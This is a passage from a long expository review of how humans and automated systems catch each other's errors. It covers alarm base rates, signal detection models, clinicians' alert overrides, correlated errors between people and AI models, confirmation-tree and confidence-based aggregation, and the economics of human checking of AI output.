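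In general, if b is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of warnings that are true is

P(error | warning) = bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

An alarm's positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are genuine. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that this value is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. Stanton and Baber, in *Comparing Verbal Media for Alarm Handling*, cite a finding that as few as 1% of alarms in power generation and manufacturing were genuine; the rest were false or merely confirmed something.

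The phrase "false-alarm rate" is confusing because some writers use it to mean the share of warnings that are false. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* quotes a false-alarm rate of 86% in a children's intensive care unit, meaning that 86% of the alarms were false. By that definition, the alarm in the example has a false-alarm rate of 98%, even though it flags only 5% of correct cases.

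A stricter threshold makes more of the warnings true but misses more errors. If the alarm's sensitivity stays the same (d′ = 3.3), the options look like this:

| Share of correct cases flagged | Errors flagged (of 100) | False alarms | Warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 76 | 500 | 13% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 50 | 50% |

For half of its warnings to be true, this alarm has to miss half of the errors.

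### Tuning the alarm and the person together

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models an alarm that alerts a person, who then makes the decision, as on flight decks and in control rooms. The alarm and the person each receive noisy evidence about the same process, and any overlap in that evidence limits how much they can help each other. The alarm uses one threshold to issue a warning, after which the person looks at the evidence and applies a different threshold.

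Designers usually choose the alarm threshold that gives the best balance of hits and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting is not the best for the person and alarm together. The team's results depend strongly on how the threshold interacts with the person's way of monitoring, so designers should consider the person's workload when they set the threshold.

The alarm in the table shows why. Suppose a missed error does 500 times as much harm as a false alarm. Judged on its own, the alarm then does best at the most lenient setting, where it flags 95 errors. But suppose a person has to check the warnings, has time for only 600, and recognizes every error they check. At the lenient setting, the person can check only about an eighth of the warnings and finds about 11 errors. At the middle setting, there are 576 warnings, so the person checks them all and finds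 76 errors, about 65 more than at the setting that is best for the alarm alone.

Even a person with a light workload has to weigh each warning correctly, by requiring less evidence to decide there is an error when an alarm has sounded than when it hasn't.

 Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, set out the standard model of this, in which the team's hit rate and false-alarm rate are

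H(team) = H(alarm) × H(person after alarm) + [1 − H(alarm)] × H(person after silence)

F(team) = F(alarm) × F(person after alarm) + [1 − F(alarm)] × F(person after silence)

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, work through a case in which the person and the alarm each have a d′ of 1, half of all cases contain an error, and a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. The person's best threshold is −0.69 without the alarm. With it, the best threshold is −1.32 after a warning and 0.31 when there is no warning. These thresholds imply that the person alone flags 88% of the errors and 58% of the correct cases. With the alarm, the person still flags 88% of the errors but only 45% of the correct cases, and d′ rises from 1 to 1.3.

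That is the best possible result, and it requires partners of similar ability. If the alarm's d′ is 0.5 and the person's is 1, together they can reach at most 1.08. If the alarm's is 2 and the person's is 1, they can reach at most 2.06, hardly better than the alarm alone.

With gains this small, a person who gives the alarm the wrong weight can easily lose more than the alarm adds. Someone who trusts a weak alarm too much performs almost as badly as the alarm, and so worse than without it, while trusting a strong alarm too little leads to worse results than the alarm would get alone. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people generally gave good alarms too little weight and worthless ones too much. Bartlett and McCarley found that people also made poor use of an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared people's results with those of seven strategies for combining two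 judgments, such as flipping a coin whenever the person and the aid disagreed, and found that people came closest to the two least efficient strategies.

### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

Researchers who study alarms call responding when an alarm sounds "compliance." They use "reliance" only for trusting the alarm's silence and attending to other things when it doesn't sound.

False alarms give people a reason to stop responding when an alarm sounds, and misses give them a reason to keep watching for errors themselves when it is silent. An alarm can deserve much more trust in one of these situations than in the other. The lenient alarm in the example is wrong 98% of the time when it sounds, but it has missed an error in only about one in 19,000 of the cases in which it is silent.

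Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested both effects with student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to hold a cursor on a target, a rough substitute for flying, while a display in the corner showed other aircraft. An alert warned them of any aircraft that would come within three miles. In one experiment, the yes-or-no alert had 10 misses and 10 false alarms for every 80 aircraft. In the other, with 12 different pilots, it had 4 misses and 16 false alarms.

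As expected, pilots whose alert missed fewer conflicts controlled the cursor with about 11% less error, presumably because they spent less time watching the traffic themselves.

The evidence on false alarms was mixed. Pilots whose alert gave more false alarms took about a second longer to respond when the joystick task was easy, but they were not significantly slower overall. With the yes-or-no alert, they complied more. They were also much better at telling conflicts from safe passes (a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89), which Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain. They concluded that a moderate excess of false alarms over misses can be worth having. But about half of the aircraft in the experiment were on a conflict course, so roughly 70% of the warnings were true even in the version with more false alarms, and the result is only weak evidence about an alarm whose warnings are true 2% of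 the time.

### Graded warnings

A yes-or-no alarm sounds the same for a near certainty as for a case that barely crosses the threshold. A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as amber for a possible conflict and red for a probable one. In principle, people can then respond quickly to the high-likelihood warnings and leave the others until they have time.

Tests of graded alerts have given conflicting results. Wickens and Colcombe also gave their pilots a three-level alert and found no general benefit. In the experiment with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, pilots responded faster with it when the joystick task was easy but slower when it was hard, and they controlled the cursor about 7% less accurately. Bartlett and McCarley list six earlier studies in which people did better with graded aids, including Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz's 1988 test of a four-level alarm. They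 also list two studies that found no such benefit, one of them by Wickens and Colcombe. In Bartlett and McCarley's own experiments, people judged whether a pattern of dots was mostly blue or orange, and did about equally well with graded and yes-or-no advice.

The benefit may be hard to find partly because the largest possible gain is small. If a person and an alarm each have a d′ of 1, together they can reach at most 1.3 when the alarm gives only a yes or no. If the alarm passed on all of its evidence and the person combined it perfectly with their own, they would reach √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. An alarm with three or four levels can provide only part of that gain, and people don't combine evidence perfectly.

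Grading should help more when errors are rare and time is short. Suppose the lenient alarm in the example also ranked its 5,090 warnings by strength. A person with time for 600 checks could start at the top and find about 76 errors instead of 11, and no one would need to choose the right threshold in advance. The pilots' task could not show this benefit because conflicts were common and there were few warnings to sort.

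### How often clinicians override alerts

Hospitals provide the largest body of evidence on how people respond to frequent warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of alerts about drugs that may interact badly. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Override rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

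A common explanation is alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss alerts that could prevent harm. But an override rate can't show whether this has happened, because clinicians are right to override false alerts. Pharmaceutical Press, a publisher of drug information, cites a study of an emergency department in which only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the alerts, and the researchers judged most of their responses appropriate. A doctor who dismissed all 382 alerts unread would have been right about 93% of the time while catching none of the errors.

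Doctors sometimes override an alert but still plan to look into the problem. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those cases, the reason they gave was that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. If they did, the alert prompted a check even though the software recorded an override.

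Clinicians may also have information that the alert doesn't reflect. They overrode 37% of the genetic alerts about painkillers overall, but 60% for patients who had already had a drug of that type and 4% for the others. They may have reasoned that a patient who had taken the drug without trouble could take it again. That is sometimes a good reason to override, but a drug can do harm on the second course that it didn't do on the first.

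Someone has to review the cases to tell good overrides from bad ones. When researchers did this for drug-interaction alerts, they judged between 3.2% and over 90% of overrides inappropriate, according to a review by O'Sullivan and colleagues. Only five of the 44 studies in the review looked at what happened to the patients.

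## Disagreement as a signal, and the errors both parties share

A team can detect some errors without a rule, a record or a sensor to check against. If a person and a machine separately answer a question that has only one right answer, and their answers differ, at least one of them is wrong. Two clerks who add up the same column of figures and get 4,310 and 4,130 know there is a mistake, though neither knows the right total. They don't know who made it, so they have to add the column again.

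If both clerks get 4,310, they learn less than if their totals differ. Both may be right, or both may have read the same smudged 7 as a 1. Agreement usually makes an answer more likely to be right, but it doesn't show them any of the errors that remain, because matching totals look the same whether they are right or wrong.

How often wrong answers match depends on how many wrong answers are possible. A yes-or-no question has only one, so two parties who are both wrong always agree. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a procedure for historical documents that relies on many wrong answers being possible. Two AI models read each entry separately, the system accepts whatever they agree on, and people settle the rest. A faded surname can be misread in a great many ways, so two models whose mistakes are unrelated will rarely produce the same wrong name. But if one misreading is much more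 natural than the others, both models may well choose it.

### How many errors disagreement exposes

Write e_H for the person's error rate, e_M for the machine's, and φ for the error correlation. On a yes-or-no question, comparing answers gives no warning when both are wrong, and the chance of that is

P(both wrong) = e_H e_M + φ √(e_H(1 − e_H) e_M(1 − e_M))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap. If each case is marked 1 when a party got it wrong and 0 when it did not, φ is the ordinary correlation between the person's marks and the machine's. It equals their covariance, P(both wrong) − e_H e_M, divided by the product of their standard deviations, √(e_H(1 − e_H)) and √(e_M(1 − e_M)). Solving for P(both wrong) gives the formula.

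Suppose the person and the machine each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. The table uses three values of φ. The first is 0, which means the errors are independent. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured the other two in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, finding 0.41 between people and an AI model and 0.60 between two AI models.

| φ | Both wrong | Disagreements | Machine errors exposed | Agreed answers that are wrong |
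|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 180 | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.41 | 47 | 106 | 53% | 5.2% |
| 0.60 | 64 | 72 | 36% | 6.9% |

Both parties are 90% accurate in every row, so accuracy figures would not show the difference between the pairs. The agreement rate would be misleading because it rises from 82% to 93% as the errors overlap more. A manager who took frequent agreement as a good sign would choose the worst pair.

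A less accurate partner can expose more of the machine's errors, but may also create more disagreements that someone has to investigate. A person who is wrong on 25% of cases, independently of the machine, exposes 75% of the machine's errors, compared with 53% for the 90% accurate person whose errors correlate with the machine's at 0.41. The first person disagrees with the machine on 300 cases to expose 75 errors, and the second on 106 to expose 53.

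Error rates also limit how far errors can overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two parties who are wrong on 10% and 5% of cases. Both are wrong on the same 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and on the same 5% if all of the better party's errors are shared, a tenfold difference with no change in accuracy. The correlation between their errors, φ, cannot exceed 0.69 in this example, so a correlation that sounds moderate can mean that the errors overlap as much as the error rates allow.

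Gorbett and colleagues also tested the common advice to have a model checked by one from a different developer. They had 15 models from five families judge true and false claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in a mixed pair still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, versus 9.8% for same-family pairs, and mixed pairs did slightly worse under another method of reading the verdicts. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it makes more sense to measure a particular pair than to choose by family.

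### Where shared errors come from

Some cases are harder than others, and that alone makes errors overlap. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 cases are so easy that neither the person nor the machine gets them wrong, and that on the other 200 each answers by a separate coin toss. Each is wrong on about 100 cases. If those errors fell at random across all 1,000 cases, both would be wrong on about 10. Instead, both are wrong on about 50, a quarter of the hard cases. The correlation between their errors is 0.44, and disagreement exposes only half of the machine's errors, even though the two never communicated.

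Software engineers in the 1980s hoped that if several teams wrote the same program independently, the versions would fail on different inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 versions and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent (recounted in Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

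People and AI models can also find the same cases hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared them on 160 puzzles about inferring the best explanation. People were right 82.5% of the time on puzzles that the model DeepSeek-R1 solved, but only 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, on those it failed.

On other tasks, people and models have difficulty with different things. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared human raters with 18 models across 19 categories of question, and models tended to do better in the categories where people did worse (a rank correlation of −0.64). On one question, three of the four raters added or left out a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to detect synthetic images. The models tended to be right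 and wrong on the same images (correlations of 0.66 to 0.84), while people's results correlated only weakly with any model's (0.26 to 0.34). A person would therefore have been a much better check on one of these models than a second model of equal accuracy.

Errors also overlap when both parties use the same information. A doctor and a prescribing program that read the same out-of-date allergy list will make the same mistake, however well each works. The overlap can also be less visible. Amoei and colleagues point out that a language model trained on medical text written by people may have picked up the mental shortcuts that mislead doctors.

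In one experiment, people watched a system for abnormal states with the help of an automated alarm while also doing an easy or difficult tracking task. The person and the alarm had separate information, partly separate information, or information that depended on the same source. The more their information overlapped, the worse the pair was at telling abnormal states from normal ones. The alarm did not always do more good than harm, especially when the overlap was large, which is probably the usual situation outside a laboratory.

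Signal detection theory predicts this decline. A person and an alarm with a d′ of 1 each can reach a joint d′ of at most 1.41 if the noise in their evidence is independent. If the noise has a correlation of r, the maximum is √(2/(1 + r)). That is 1.15 when r is 0.5, and 1 when all the noise is shared, so the alarm then adds nothing.

### When one party has seen the other's answer

Two parties can start out with different errors and lose that advantage by communicating. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which clinicians and a language model worked on the same diagnoses. In a later analysis of 58 of the cases, the model's list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when the model answered second, but 3% of the time when it answered first. The sample is small, but the difference is large. A clinician who takes the model's matching list as a second opinion may be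 seeing their own diagnoses repeated.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, found a milder effect among people in the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of participants forecast world events. Some forecasters had the same training, which the organizers assigned at random, and some worked in teams whose members could see each other's forecasts. After adjusting for question difficulty and individual accuracy, Beaumaster and Schrater found that sharing the same training made no difference to how often two people were wrong together. But two members of the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people from different teams, and three members 1.21 times as often.

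The organizers may not have formed the teams at random, so people who already thought alike could have ended up together. The effect is also small compared with the effect of hard questions. Any three forecasters were all wrong about 2.7 times as often as if their errors had been independent. Still, the result suggests that a team can safely teach everyone the same method, as long as people write down their own answers before seeing anyone else's.

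### Why better accuracy doesn't remove shared errors

Shared errors can persist even as models improve and make fewer errors overall. Beaumaster and Schrater tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Language models read the opening rounds and judged which of two hint conventions each player was using. From the weakest model to the strongest, the error rate on players who had received a hint fell from 32% to 11%, but the chance that three copies of the model all misread the same player fell only from 16% to 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, that chance would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%.

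The strongest model rarely made mistakes on one attempt that it didn't repeat on the next, so most of its remaining mistakes were ones that nearly every copy made. When one copy of the weakest model misread a player, the other copies did too 41% of the time. For the strongest model, the figure was 78%. By Beaumaster and Schrater's measure, three copies of the strongest model were equivalent to only 1.11 independent observers.

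Those were copies of one model, an extreme case, but skilled people also share their remaining errors. When three forecasters were drawn from the most accurate tenth, all three were wrong on 2.95% of questions, about twenty times the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. A hospital that replaces its diagnostic model with a more accurate one therefore can't assume that doctors will catch the same share of the new model's errors. If the new model no longer makes the obvious mistakes, the ones it still makes may be those that doctors make too.

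Shared errors do harm when one party checks the other's work, but they can help in other arrangements. Suppose each party is wrong 20% of the time. If the task fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. But if a person fills in one half of a form and a machine fills in the other, a mistake in either half spoils the form. Independent errors then spoil 36% of forms, while fully shared errors spoil only 20% because both parties make their mistakes on the same forms.

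### Measuring the overlap

To find out how much their errors overlap, a team needs the human and the machine to answer the same cases separately, and it usually needs the correct answers too. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals do this before adopting a language model. Clinicians would record their diagnosis first, the model would get the same information, and evaluators would compare both with a reference diagnosis.

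In their invented example, 1,000 cases include 80 that only the clinician gets wrong, 60 that only the model gets wrong and 15 that both get wrong. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 7 cases, so the overlap is 2.1 times the chance level. But the correlation between the two sets of errors is only 0.10, and disagreement still exposes 60 of the model's 75 errors, or 80%. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the overlap is more than, say, 1.2 times the chance level, which seems strict when errors are this rare.

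Rare errors are also hard to measure. If the errors in the example were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would have only a 3% chance of showing that the overlap was below the 1.2 limit, and even an audit of 20,000 cases would have only a 60% chance. Few hospitals can collect that many cases with reliable reference diagnoses, and those that can would have to start again after any major update to the model.

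Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It uses pairs of statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." Anyone who accepts both has made a mistake, and we can know this without doing the arithmetic. If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. If they also both accept the true statement in 6 of those, the check reveals 6 shared errors. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, so its answers are consistent and look correct. In the models' written answers, the check revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset and the models. It reveals fewer as models become more consistent, even if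 they are no more accurate. Other methods use how often two reviewers agree to estimate how many errors both missed, but they usually assume that the reviewers' errors are independent, and that assumption is in doubt here.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Once a disagreement has revealed an error, someone still has to decide who is right. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person decides if the first person and the AI disagree. If the first person and the AI agree, their answer stands.

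The ten datasets in the comparison covered skin cancer and colonoscopy (two each), beer reviews, book reviews, fake hotel reviews, deepfake videos, news headlines and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested. In all, 1,229 people made 41,809 judgments on 3,220 cases. None of them had used the tree. Berger and colleagues simulated its decisions by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI, using every possible combination of first judge and tiebreaker.

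The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The average gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). When the AI also explained its advice, the tree was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and clearly less accurate in only three. Those three all involved hotel reviews, where people judging alone were right just 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers.

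What happened after a disagreement explains both the gain and its cost.

| Disagreement | Share of all cases | Tiebreaker right | Person with advice right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 71% | 34% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 47% | 80% |

Unlike a person who receives advice, a tiebreaker has no earlier answer to defend, and so sides with a correct AI twice as often. But when the AI is wrong, the tiebreaker has to work out the right answer from scratch, on a case that may also be hard for people. Tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, slightly below chance.

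The tree is therefore more accurate than advice, but it catches fewer of the AI's errors. Per hundred cases, it produces about eight more right answers where the AI was right and three or four fewer where the AI was wrong. If following a wrong AI answer does more than two or three times as much harm as overruling a right one, advice is the better choice. This might well be true of a clinic where the AI's typical error is a missed melanoma.

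The comparison also gives the tree more human labor, because the tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases and advice never did. When this second person, the tiebreaker, came from the most accurate third of people, the tree beat advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on how good the first person was. With a tiebreaker from the least accurate third, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff as tiebreakers, since they would see only the disputed cases.

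A tiebreaker can't help if everyone finds the same cases hard. In the coin-tossing example, the person and the machine disagree on 100 of the 200 hard cases. A tiebreaker who also has to guess gets 50 of them right, so the team gets 900 right answers in total, the same number as either party alone. The machine is wrong in 50 of the 100 disagreements, but the team can't tell which 50.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), the mathematical companion paper, finds the same pattern in simulations. When people's judgments are highly correlated with each other's and with the machine's, the tree never beats both the machine alone and a majority vote of three people. When the correlations are low, it can beat both, provided people and the machine are about equally accurate. On six real datasets, the tree was up to 10 points more accurate than the majority vote and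 needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

### Settling disagreements by confidence

A team with only one person can go with whichever party is more confident. This works only if confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and this difference in confidence can matter more than accuracy. For example, a person might be right 70% of the time and unable to tell which of their answers are doubtful. If the AI is right 80% of the time but always equally confident, the best the team can do is follow it and score 80%. Another AI might be right only 75% of the time but unsure on exactly the cases it gets wrong. If the person takes over those cases and gets 70% of them right, the team scores 92.5%.

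Real systems are never that good at spotting their own errors, but the principle holds in milder cases. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers derive the conditions under which a less accurate partner makes a better team, and find such cases among people and AI models classifying distorted photographs. A person can even improve the decisions of a more accurate AI. *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, describes a method of weighting judgments by confidence that did better than either partner alone, including on tasks where the AI was more accurate than the person.

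Shared errors limit these gains. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) presents a theorem that if the correlation between the two parties' errors is above a certain threshold, no rule that uses only their answers and the confidence in each can beat the more accurate party.

When the human and the machine disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The team can outperform the more accurate of the two only by picking the right one in these cases more often than it would by always following the more accurate one. As their errors overlap more, a growing share of the remaining disagreements are cases where neither has much evidence. Their confidence is then a poor guide to who is right, and the team might as well follow the more accurate one every time.

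The direction of this argument is more convincing than the exact threshold. Guo and colleagues put the threshold for two equally accurate parties at roughly their accuracy. For example, they say that two parties who are each right 80% of the time can gain only if their error correlation is below 0.8. But their formula is exact only when accuracy is close to 50%. At 80% accuracy, the full formula gives a threshold of 3.2, and a correlation can't be higher than 1. A hospital couldn't use this threshold to decide whether a particular doctor and model are worth combining.

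The data do support the general pattern. Guo and colleagues analyzed 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition model, on photographs from 16 categories. Pairs below the predicted threshold, about 0.2 for 16 categories, gained an average of 4.2 points over their better member. Pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which could be chance. The theorem also doesn't cover conversation, where the two parties can reach an answer that neither started with.

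Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a limit that applies even when both parties are perfectly calibrated, meaning that each is right on 95% of the answers it is 95% sure of. If a fixed rule for combining their probabilities is guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate party, it must always follow the same party, except when the other is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities and following the more confident party both lack this guarantee, because in some settings they do worse than either party alone.

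Calibration describes all of a party's answers together, but the party may be right much more or less often on the answers that the other party disputes. Say a machine reports 95% confidence on each of 1,000 cases and is right on 950, and a doctor disagrees with it on 60. In one clinic, those 60 include all 50 of the machine's errors, so the machine is right on only 10 of the disputed cases. In another clinic, the doctor is wrong on all 60. The machine reports the same 95% in both clinics, but when the two disagree, the first clinic should follow the doctor and the second should follow the machine.

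A team can tell which situation it is in only if it has good reason to think the errors are independent or a record of who was right when the two disagreed. The exception for certainty is useful in practice because it lets one party overrule the other's obvious errors and otherwise not intervene. Peng and colleagues give the example of tennis and soccer, where officials leave line and offside calls to a machine when it is certain.

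## Why people check less as the machine becomes more reliable

To catch a machine's error by comparing answers, a person has to work out their own answer or at least read the machine's. People tend to do less of both when the machine is nearly always right. Someone who has used the same tax software for six years without finding a mistake may sign this year's return without adding anything up.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often or less thoroughly than its real error rate and the stakes warrant. An auditor who used to read every invoice in full might now open only one in fifty, or open them all but read only the totals. If the auditor misses an error this way, it is because they didn't really examine the invoice, not because they misjudged it. People who do examine a machine's answer can still be swayed by it, but that is a separate problem.

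Checking less isn't complacent in itself. If the tax software really has improved, some of the old checking was wasted effort.

### Two monitoring experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In a flight simulation on a personal computer, 40 people did a manual tracking task and a fuel-management task for four 30-minute sessions. At the same time, they had to catch any system malfunctions that an automated routine missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

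After about 20 minutes with the automation, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. The constant group included people whose system had low reliability throughout, so the result doesn't prove that reliable machines make people careless. Perhaps changes in reliability gave people a reason to keep checking.

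When people had only the monitoring to do, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was, so they were able to see the failures. When they had two other tasks as well, they presumably looked at the monitoring display less, though missed failures alone can't prove where anyone was looking. Looking less may have been reasonable, because a person with three tasks has to neglect something, and the task that already has automated help is a sensible choice. We would need to know how much attention the monitoring deserved before calling this complacency.

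Four years earlier, Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, expected to find a similar loss but mostly didn't. Forty students spent two hours watching a simulated radar screen that showed 16 aircraft on two flight paths. They had to notice when two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which meant constantly comparing numbers. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced 22 of the 24 such pairs. It missed one in the first half-hour and one near the end.

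The 20 students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed, and the 20 without it caught 36 of the same 40. In both groups, every undetected conflict came in the last half-hour, which suggests that the cause was tiredness rather than trust in the aid.

Students with the aid showed one sign of complacency. They took 28 seconds on average to find its first miss, while students without it took 14. By the end, the gap had narrowed to 26 seconds versus 24, but only because the students without the aid had slowed down.

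Thackray and Touchstone thought the students might have stayed alert because the instructions made catching the aid's misses an important part of the job. The students also had only one screen to watch, which fits the later finding that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do. But the result is weak evidence that complacency is harmless. With only 40 chances per group, the aid could have lowered detection by 15 percentage points without the study showing it. The aid also missed one pair in twelve, and Thackray and Touchstone warned that their results might not hold for future systems that almost never fail.

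### When checking is worth the cost

Checking takes time, so whether someone should do it depends on what they can expect to gain. Write p for the probability that the machine is wrong on a case, d for the chance that a check catches the error, L for the loss if the error goes through, and c for the cost of the check. Inspection pays when

p × d × L > c

Suppose a check costs $2 of someone's time and catches half of all errors, and an uncaught error costs $200. If the machine is wrong in one in ten cases, a check is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = $10 on average, five times what it costs. If the machine is wrong in one in 200 cases, a check is worth only 50 cents. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 2%.

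Over 1,000 cases at the lower error rate, checking everything would cost $2,000 and save $500, so a reviewer is right to skip all the checks. The catch rate then falls from 50% to zero, but only five errors get through, compared with 50 when the error rate was higher and the reviewer checked everything.

This reasoning goes wrong if a few errors cost far more than the rest. If one error in fifty costs $50,000 instead of $200, the average error costs about $1,200, and a check at the lower error rate is worth $3, more than it costs. But a reviewer who has seen ten errors has an 82% chance of having seen no expensive ones, and may keep assuming that errors cost $200.

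Using the overall error rate to decide whether to check also goes wrong if errors cluster. A machine that errs on 0.5% of cases overall might err on 20% of handwritten forms, which make up 2% of the work, and on 0.1% of everything else. Checking a handwritten form is then worth $20, and checking anything else is worth 10 cents. A reviewer who knows only the overall rate would check nothing, while one who knows where the errors cluster can check the 20 handwritten forms in every 1,000 cases, spend $40, and catch two of the five errors.

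An estimate of p can also go out of date. If a software update raises the error rate to 5%, a check becomes worth $5. But a reviewer who has stopped checking won't see the evidence of the change, and even people who do check find a fall in reliability hard to notice. Occasional checks keep the estimate of p current, a benefit the inequality leaves out.

The chance of catching an error, d, may itself fall as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. A more reliable machine may therefore make people worse at checking as well as giving them less reason to check. If d falls from 0.5 to 0.25 as the machine improves, the break-even error rate doubles from 2% to 4%.

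Hardly anyone does these calculations, but people do seem to respond to the quantities in them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable.

### The rising cost of motivating inspection

The person who checks often doesn't bear the loss from a missed error. For example, an insurer pays for the mistakes that a clerk would have to spend time catching. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who verify an AI's output only when it benefits them personally. In the model, rewarding verification makes it worthwhile for a wider range of workers and narrows the range in which using AI lowers quality.

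Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that motivating people to check AI's work gets more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox (Knowledge at Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). An employer usually can't see how carefully someone checked, so it has to pay for correct results. But if the AI is nearly always right, a worker who checks nothing will earn nearly as much as one who checks carefully.

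The bonus needed to motivate checking rises as the AI becomes more reliable. Checking raises the worker's chance of a correct result by p × d, so a bonus of R for each correct result motivates checking only if R × p × d is at least c. With the numbers above, R must be at least $40 when the AI is wrong in one case in ten and at least $800 when it is wrong in one in 200. At the lower error rate, nearly every result is correct, so the employer would pay $800 on nearly every case to prevent an occasional $200 loss. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better."

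A firm in this position may limit its use of AI, drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) had already modelled a similar trade-off between the better choices an AI might make and the need to give people a reason to make an effort.

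Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay is proportional to accuracy, it has to grow at least as fast as 1/p to keep people checking as the AI's error rate, p, falls. Other schemes might slow that growth, but none that depends only on accuracy can stop it. Yin, Su and Li propose planting errors in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus for each one the worker corrects. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, the worker's incentive to check depends on that 5%, even if the AI itself rarely fails. This works only if workers can't tell the planted errors from real ones.

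These results depend on pay never falling below zero. An employer that could fine a worker $800 for every missed error wouldn't have to pay an $800 bonus on all the other cases. Few people would accept such a contract, but the risk of dismissal or a malpractice suit has a similar effect. The models also assume that workers care only about money and effort. The students at the radar screen apparently kept looking because they took the job seriously, though they had to keep looking for only two hours.

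### Loss of practice

People who stop looking for errors may also become worse at finding them. Bainbridge expected this to happen to process operators, and the best-known recent evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

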